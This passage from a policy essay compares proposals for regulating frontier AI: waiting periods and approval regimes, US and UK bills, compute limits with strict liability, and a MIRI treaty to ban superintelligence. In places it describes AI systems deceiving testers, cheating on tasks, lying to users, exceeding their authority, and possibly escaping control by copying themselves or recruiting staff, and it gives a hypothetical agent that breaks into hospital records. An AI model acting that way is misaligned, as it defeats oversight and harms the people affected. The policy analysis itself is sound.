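The fifth principle goes further than the second because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to earn permission as an aircraft maker does. Suppose a model can do a month of AI research without help, and the agency has ruled that such models need protection against theft by foreign governments. The agency can stop a developer who lacks that protection from training or using the model, even though nobody has shown that this particular model is about to hurt anyone. Together, these principles would also cover the internal agent that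 the EU AI Act probably misses.

### What a waiting period would do

The effect of the speed limit depends on how long companies take to develop each model. Suppose each generation takes 120 days of work, none of which can be done during the wait. Without a wait, a company completes six generations in 720 days, or about two years. With a 60-day wait, each generation takes 180 days, so the company completes four in the same period. The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI did enough of the research to halve the working time.

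| Wait after each generation | Generations in 720 days, at 120 days of work each | Generations in 720 days, at 60 days of work each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 |
| 14 days | about 5.4 | about 9.7 |
| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | about 3.4 | 4.8 |

At an assumed speed of six model generations in two years, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would reduce its total by about half a generation. A 60-day wait would reduce the total by a third. But if AI doubled the speed of the work, the company would still produce six generations in two years with a 60-day wait.

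A fixed wait has more effect as research gets faster. Even if AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow at most eight generations in 720 days, and a 14-day wait at most 51. The best argument for the proposal is that it would slow current development modestly but would greatly slow the runaway process that people fear most.

The sum leaves out the useful work a company could do during the wait, when staff could prepare data, build data centres and run experiments with the previous model. If half of a 60-day wait overlapped with such work, the company would get through 4.8 generations instead of four. The sum also leaves out differences in the size of generations. A company that had to wait after each one might take bigger steps, which would give evaluators fewer chances to notice a new danger. Or it might take many small steps, with no model "significantly"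 more capable than the last, and avoid the wait.

Inspectors would also have to work out what people were using the new model for. An engineer who asks it to repair a faulty training program may be doing safety research, building the next model, or both. Embedded evaluators could read the logs but would often have to guess the purpose.

A 60-day wait may be too short. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, even with unusual access and the company's cooperation. The power to extend the wait matters because people may not find problems in the time allowed.

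### What Washington has considered

In September 2025, before Amodei made his proposals, Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with Richard Blumenthal as a co-sponsor. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including training data and the model itself. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill counts publishing an open-source model as a release.

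The department would run classified tests, try to defeat each system's safeguards and watch for loss of control and deception. It would also have to assess artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines, and draw up options, including nationalisation, for extreme cases. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might recommend licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

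S. 2938 is stricter than a disclosure law, but it does not require approval. According to Legisletter's summary, a developer must take part in the programme before releasing a system, but the summary does not mention any requirement that the system pass. A company whose model did badly could apparently still release it unless Congress acted on the results. The bill was still in committee when the summary appeared.

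The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill that two House members released in June 2026, relies on private auditors. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). For three years, it would also override state rules on how companies develop models.

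The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) sets an unusual standard of safety. It defines acceptable risk reduction as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. Drug regulators make a similar comparison, but the patient who accepts a drug's risks may also benefit from it. An AGI developer could estimate such high expected benefits, including cures for most diseases, that they outweigh a considerable chance of disaster for people who never agreed to that risk. The draft would also make CAISI permanent, but the center's listed duties are mostly to evaluate models and write voluntary standards. Amodei's plan would need an agency with much greater powers.

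The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which would set duties according to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a supporter, wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This addition is important for a system that might escape control, because the imminent stage could be very short.

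*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also require them to design models to try to prevent catastrophic risks. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

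President Trump preferred a voluntary system. His executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and told security agencies to devise classified tests. That same month, however, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Members of both parties asked what the legal basis was, and a legal technology firm sued, as Lau and colleagues report. The government can therefore already stop a model if it is determined enough, but it has published no standard for when it will do so, and developers have no clear procedure for responding. An approval law could supply both, which would limit the government's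 power as well as extend it.

Reuters reported that OpenAI joined the calls for legislation on 9 September by asking for mandatory national safety rules (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Common Dreams considers Amodei's later proposal more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those of OpenAI and other large companies.

Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October the company circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could act on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington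 halts dangerous AI*. The draft would override some state rules, but six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The November midterms gave the Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Steven Cohen, a public affairs scholar at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so a strong law would need many Republican votes.

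### Who would control the regulator

Critics of Amodei's plan expect regulatory capture from the start, meaning that the regulator would serve the industry it oversees. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that established laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but does not discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

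Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies. Hot Air includes the counterargument that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. That threshold would cover many models well behind the frontier, but it might not affect small companies if the law also kept the revenue and research spending tests from Anthropic's June framework.

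Newcomers would still be at a disadvantage once they reached the threshold. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on research could easily pay for testing, but months of waiting for approval could ruin a company whose only product was the model under review. A deadline for the agency's decision would help, but it would also pressure the agency to approve models it did not yet understand.

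Hot Air also charges that the outside evaluators belong to a safety movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Much of the article is insinuation, but the concern is reasonable because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them know each other. Anthropic's October draft would also let developers pay their auditors directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This arrangement shares some weaknesses with the credit rating system before 2008. A government that wanted independent judgments would have to hire and train its own evaluators.

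Even honest officials might not know enough. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) notes that governments have spent decades learning why aircraft crash, whereas Amodei admits that smarter models are better at deceiving their testers and that developers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. The article doubts that the government understands any better.

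An agency probably doesn't know more than the company it regulates, but it can still be useful because it loses nothing when it delays a product. It does need to know enough to avoid relying on the company's word. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An AI agency would start with far less experience than the FAA had.

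### The effect on competition with China

Amodei's proposed law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei estimates the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how waiting would affect that lead. If American companies waited 60 days after every generation and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would complete four generations in 720 days and the Chinese six. The two-generation difference represents 240 days of work, or about eight months, which would use up most or all of the lead.

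The lead may also be smaller than Amodei thinks. Freedom Bunker cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in early November, scores within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing only two months earlier. One index is weak evidence, though, and a company can do well on a benchmark without matching a rival's best internal model.

Amodei would slow China down too. He would combine domestic regulation with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He also wants better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. To the extent that Chinese laboratories rely on copying, slower American progress would slow them as well, and the sum above would overstate the loss. But each of these measures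 has to work for years, while the wait would delay American companies from the first day.

How much this should count depends on what a country would gain by building AGI first. Eight months could matter a great deal if the first country gains a lasting advantage, but being first has little value if nobody can yet control such a system.

### Whether slowing down is enough

Others think the plan is far too weak. In remarks reported by Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI says that the waiting periods are too short and that the industry could still get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. The figures above partly support him, because a 60-day wait in the illustration only cancels out a doubling of speed, and METR has already measured such a doubling at Anthropic.

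Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would continue the same dangerous work, "but now with a stamp of approval". The Patriot Post cites much the same uncertainty to question giving the government power to block models. But without that power, the decision stays with developers, who cannot reliably judge the danger either. This matters most where a mistake could be irreversible.

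Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar also want to stop development rather than slow it, and have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

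He gives a better reply in his fifth principle. An agency with the power to block any model that lacked adequate safeguards could block every model until such safeguards existed. With strict thresholds, pacing would amount to a pause until companies solved the safety problem, and with lenient ones it would change very little. The principles leave the choice of thresholds to the agency. That is a lot of discretion, and Congress has not yet given the agency the power to block any model.

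Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that Anthropic would support such a law. In October he called the company's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November essay, he pointed out that this draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had backed and that it contained almost none of what Amodei was now recommending. He suggested that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and publicly ask whether Anthropic supports it.

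## Prohibiting superintelligence by statute and treaty

Supporters of a ban think nobody could safely examine a superintelligence once it existed, so they want legislatures and treaties to forbid building one. They don't want an agency to decide when development must stop, as one would under Amodei's fifth principle.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Less than a year later, politicians in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

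### The argument from control

Most AI rules assume that a developer trains a model, tests it and then decides whether to release it. This order makes sense if the model stays contained during testing. A superintelligence might escape before the tests produced any useful results, by deceiving its testers, copying itself to other computers or persuading an employee to help. If nobody could regain control, no later fine, recall or amendment would help. On this view, legal controls have to apply before the training run.

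Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone else. Their argument has several premises, and people dispute all of them.

The first is that developers could build superintelligence fairly soon. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts that give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research, and they think superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years. If these forecasts are decades too early, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm, since it would forbid something nobody could do. Limits on training would do much more harm, because they would apply to ordinary AI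 in the meantime.

They also assume that nobody will know how to control such a system in time. An automated process shapes a model's behavior by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. Today's models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and users can still get past their safeguards through conversation. Scher and colleagues expect control to get harder as models improve.

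Some developers hope that AI will do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that an early system may be too weak to solve the safety problem, and a stronger one too dangerous to trust. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't rule out every use, because people can check a mathematical proof or rerun an experiment without trusting the system that suggested it.

The third premise is that losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent and probably fatal. Scher and colleagues think it might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. There is no direct evidence for this, because no such system exists. In the Hugging Face attack and the later incidents, agents exceeded their authority, which supports the second premise. But people stopped those agents, so the incidents are much weaker evidence for the third.

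Nobody can calculate the probability of the worst outcome, so supporters of prohibition rely on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, a minority of respondents at leading AI conferences (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is unacceptable, because governments strictly regulate nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill far fewer people.

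That comparison is persuasive within limits, but to reduce the risk, a ban also needs some way to detect and stop developers who ignore it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

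The sponsors relied heavily on that summer's incidents. They also pointed out, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if they could not operate their technology safely, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to honor this promise. This complaint was unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused some work in August, although Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge.

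The Act would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The term covers any system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published three weeks earlier, referred to systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which could have banned AGI too.

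The Act would also immediately pause American developers' work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The EU uses the same figure to presume systemic risk, but it requires developers to assess their models rather than stop work.

It is hard to say how long that would take. The Department of Homeland Security began work within months of the law that created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists and then write rules, and rulemaking often takes a federal agency more than a year. The president would also have a lot of influence over the timing. A president who disliked regulation could quickly appoint people who would write weak rules, while one who disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

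After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, as Stan reports. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Act would therefore also require approval for models below superintelligence. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, which should include internal use.

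Some of those systems might also be banned. Roll Call reports that the Act would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, a ban on the ability to deceive would cover many models already on sale, so the department would have to decide how much deception to allow. But the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, which suggests that a developer could usually repair a model instead of abandoning it.

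The department would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. If the argument for the ban is right, officials may be unable to destroy one. The power makes more sense for a system that meets the legal definition but is still under control, or for one that investigators find switched off.

A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that it would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prison might deter engineers more than founders, since engineers usually gain less from success and can get another job.

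Support also came from inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

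The bill has little chance in the present Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They told reporters in September that it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both houses in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even then, President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations, also in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

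### The British bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel's British one to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Sobel's bill lacks government support, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without it because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time. A British ban would affect some important work because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American parent could move that work abroad.

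### Aguirre's limits on computing power

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a different plan. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build AGI. His plan would prevent the development of AGI as well as superintelligence, and it relies less than the American bill on courts being able to decide what counts as superintelligence.

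Aguirre describes AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Many useful products have one or two of these properties. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive, and a protein-design program may beat any scientist at a single task. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but mostly waits for instructions. Aguirre thinks a system with all three properties would tend to replace people instead of helping them and be much harder to control.

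Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Developers would have to measure and report their computing. A data centre running constantly at the speed limit would reach the training limit in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. No publicly known model had passed the training limit when he wrote. If Hot Air is right that today's leading models use about 10^27 operations, they have now reached it, and the limit would block the next generation.

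Below the limit, Aguirre would regulate systems in tiers, according to how many of the three properties they have.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No special duty | No special duty |
| Strong in one | No special duty | Rules that depend on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Independent audits and an approved safety case |
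| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case, including proof that people can control the system and switch it off |
| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level. Countries could raise the computing limits only by international agreement. These are risk tiers, as in the EU AI Act, but they don't depend on how a provider describes its product. The agent that fills 20 posts would be in the same tier whether its developer advertised it for recruitment or office work.

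Regulators would have to decide what counts as a strong property, which is a smaller version of the problem of defining AGI. Customers can also change a system's properties. Osmond and Jego described how a general but passive chatbot gains a good deal of autonomy if someone puts it in a loop and gives it tools. Its developer might have passed the audits for a system with two strong properties, but the customer would be running one with three.

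### Strict liability and safe harbours

Aguirre adds liability rules to give developers a reason to stay well below the limits. The proposal would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where a company may have to pay for a neighbor's broken windows even if it took every precaution.

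Suppose the recruitment agent has all three properties, decides to check applicants' backgrounds, and breaks into a hospital's records. Under negligence law, the hospital would have to show that the developer or the recruiting firm had failed to take reasonable care. That might be impossible if experts disagreed about what reasonable care was and the evidence was in the developer's logs. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the agent broke in and that harm resulted.

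Liability in Aguirre's version would also be joint and several, so the hospital could recover the whole sum from any of the responsible companies and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable and, in the worst cases, face criminal charges.

Developers who keep their systems weak, narrow or passive would qualify for safe harbours, which replace strict liability with the ordinary fault-based rules. The firm in the example could buy a program that only ranks CVs, or a general assistant that needs approval before every step, and either would probably be cheaper to insure than the autonomous agent. The law would therefore push companies towards safer designs without officials having to choose them.

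Liability works best as an incentive for harms that a company can afford to pay for, and Aguirre's computing limits are meant to address the rest. Liability could still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly, because the kind of system that would break into a hospital's records is also the most likely to escape control. Common Dreams reports that Casar wants the American bill to target recursive self-improvement. Aguirre's liability rules would be weakest there, because an AI agent that a company uses internally to improve its successor may hurt nobody until it is too late to sue.

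### The MIRI draft agreement

An American or British statute could not bind a laboratory in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, is meant to cover all countries.

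The draft agreement aims to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which might take decades according to the draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, with room for other powerful states later. The restrictions would start before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence too quickly for people to react.

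The agreement prohibits any new training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, and a smaller run needs neither. The ceiling is so low that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. That amount is below the threshold in the American bill and about 1/250 of Aguirre's limit. People could still use existing models.

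To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a cluster of 16 needs about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored group could therefore carry out a run that legally requires approval, but a prohibited run would take it years.

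Better algorithms could undo this protection. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 today. The cluster of 16 chips could then do in 18 days what now takes it five years. The same trend would weaken Aguirre's fixed limit and the American threshold.

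The agreement would therefore restrict research on making general AI more capable and research that would help people evade monitoring. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

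States outside the agreement would not be able to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The coalition would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that still refused. If a state or a private group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions to stop violations of arms control agreements. One well-known intervention was Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor in Iraq, which the UN Security Council condemned.

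The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions for lifting them include several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and a single AI project under international monitoring. The American ban has no end date, though Congress could repeal it.

### Comparison with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

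Much of this design resembles the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors mainly track uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make. The MIRI agreement would track AI chips for similar reasons, since frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few companies can produce them. The nuclear treaty also protects peaceful uses, such as power stations, as the MIRI draft protects self-driving cars.

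The two agreements differ most in how they treat the leading powers. The nuclear treaty lets five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons while they pursue negotiations on disarmament, a promise that many other members regard as broken. The MIRI agreement would forbid every country to build superintelligence, including the United States and China. That makes it fairer, and it also requires more of the two countries whose consent matters most. It isn't completely equal, because those two would run the Executive Council and keep the advanced models they already have.

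The MIRI agreement would also restrict science and private business more than the nuclear treaty does. The nuclear treaty guarantees members' right to do research for peaceful purposes, while the MIRI agreement would prohibit AI research that advanced general capabilities, even if its purpose was peaceful. Inspectors would also have to enter ordinary data centres, which handle data such as hospital records and online shopping orders.

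Enforcement also differs. The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Members of the MIRI coalition could act without waiting for the Council. Scher and colleagues want a faster response because a state that seized its own chips might need little time to train a dangerous model. But a state could wrongly suspect a rival, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres might start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

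The nuclear treaty's record partly supports both sides. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world has survived these failures, but if the argument for a ban is correct, the world would not survive even one superintelligence that nobody could control.

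### What a ban would give up

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that a ban would forfeit the benefits of more capable AI. Casar replies that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is hopeful about medical breakthroughs. Aguirre expects that narrow or passive tools could provide most of what people want from AGI. This is plausible for well-defined problems, such as predicting a protein's shape, but less so for work that requires combining knowledge from many fields over several months, where general systems would help most.

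Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up some benefits. A rough calculation shows when that might be worth it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a halt that delayed it by 20 years would result in 120 million more deaths. If the halt also removed a 10% chance that all eight billion people would die, it would save 800 million lives on average. If it removed only a 1% chance, it would save 80 million, fewer than the 120 million lost to the delay.

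This leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and counting them strongly favors the halt. It also assumes the halt works completely, and a less effective one would save fewer people. Supporters and critics can therefore agree about the benefits and still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is or how much a ban would reduce that likelihood.

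### Whether governments could agree to stop

Amodei's objection that a halt is infeasible is strongest against a country acting alone. If Scher and colleagues are right that China would catch up in six months, a year-long American pause while a department hired its staff could give China the lead. The American bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause would begin before either took effect. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

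Casar compares the agreements he wants with those of the Cold War, in remarks posted on Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while they distrusted each other deeply. But both already had more than enough weapons to deter an attack, so neither had to give up the chance of a decisive victory. A government that believes superintelligence will bring such a victory is harder to bring into an agreement. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

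Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures between governments, then add restrictions as concern grew. That is a reasonable way to begin, and arms control has often developed in stages, but it doesn't answer Amodei's objection for now. Delay is also dangerous by their own argument, because an agreement becomes harder to monitor as chips spread and algorithms improve. The measures governments can accept now may be too weak by the time they accept the rest.

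The draft may already be partly out of date. Scher and colleagues claimed that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that limits on training would no longer be enough if developers trained an AI that could do a large part of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people ran existing models. METR's finding that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that developers are at least approaching this point. A version written today would probably need to restrict the use of some current models, which would make it more intrusive and less popular.

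Even a successful agreement might not last as long as intended. If one government suspected another of running a secret project, it would have to choose between trusting the inspectors and starting a project of its own. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh these risks, and that nobody can predict how well the enforcement measures would work.

### The power needed to enforce a ban

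A halt lasting decades would give governments a great deal of power over computing. Officials could enter data centres, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Many universities own more than 16 advanced chips, so academic laboratories would need monitoring too. A government could use these powers against a company or scientist it disliked.

Scher and colleagues accept that this could encourage authoritarianism but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. To limit the risk of abuse, they propose defining the authorities' powers narrowly, making their work more transparent and sharing control among several countries. Sharing control between the United States and China would make it harder for either to misuse the system abroad,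 but it would do little to protect researchers in either country from their own government.

The comparison also depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is close, a temporary expansion of government power may be much less dangerous than letting a few executives control superintelligence. If it is far away, people would live under the new powers for a long time with little protection in return. Legislators could guard against this by making the ban expire unless they renewed it, but a company could then prepare for the expiry date.

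The research restrictions would be especially hard to enforce in the United States, where the First Amendment protects publication. Scher and colleagues point out that the American government already restricts nuclear research. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed similar information. A single leak of a better training algorithm could do far more damage, because the algorithm could be useful to anyone with a small cluster of chips, whereas very few readers of that article could have built a bomb.

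## The case against a special regime for AGI

People who propose approval regimes or bans assume that AGI needs its own rules. Many others disagree, though few of them want no rules at all. Most object to laws that apply to a system because it is generally capable, regardless of how it is used. Their reasons differ and sometimes conflict. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy and someone who thinks America must build it first may both oppose licensing, but it would take different evidence to change their minds.

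### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case against a special regime for AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they class AI with electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan accepted that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolutions did, but he expects the change to take decades.

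A new capability affects the economy only after companies build products with it, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics. The next month, a columnist noted in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* that his bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a transfer of funds. One bank's example proves little, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this sort of gap between capability and use. If they are right, hospitals, banks and their regulators will have time to adapt, and the law can concentrate on how people use AI.

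Criminals can use AI without waiting for banks to reorganise around it, however. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that AI's economic effects had been normal so far but thought its risks were not. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute. They conceded that slow adoption does not slow attackers and based their case on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

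Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software that searches automatically for security flaws. Such tools have been better than people for years, and anyone can download them. The tools mostly improved security, because defenders had the same ones as attackers and better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor propose funding AI-assisted testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewarding people who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that the transition will be rough and that the American government is bad at this kind of work.

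They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this test, the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to enact is less extraordinary than the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June. They also think restricting access is brittle. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and a cheaper way to train models could defeat the whole policy at once.

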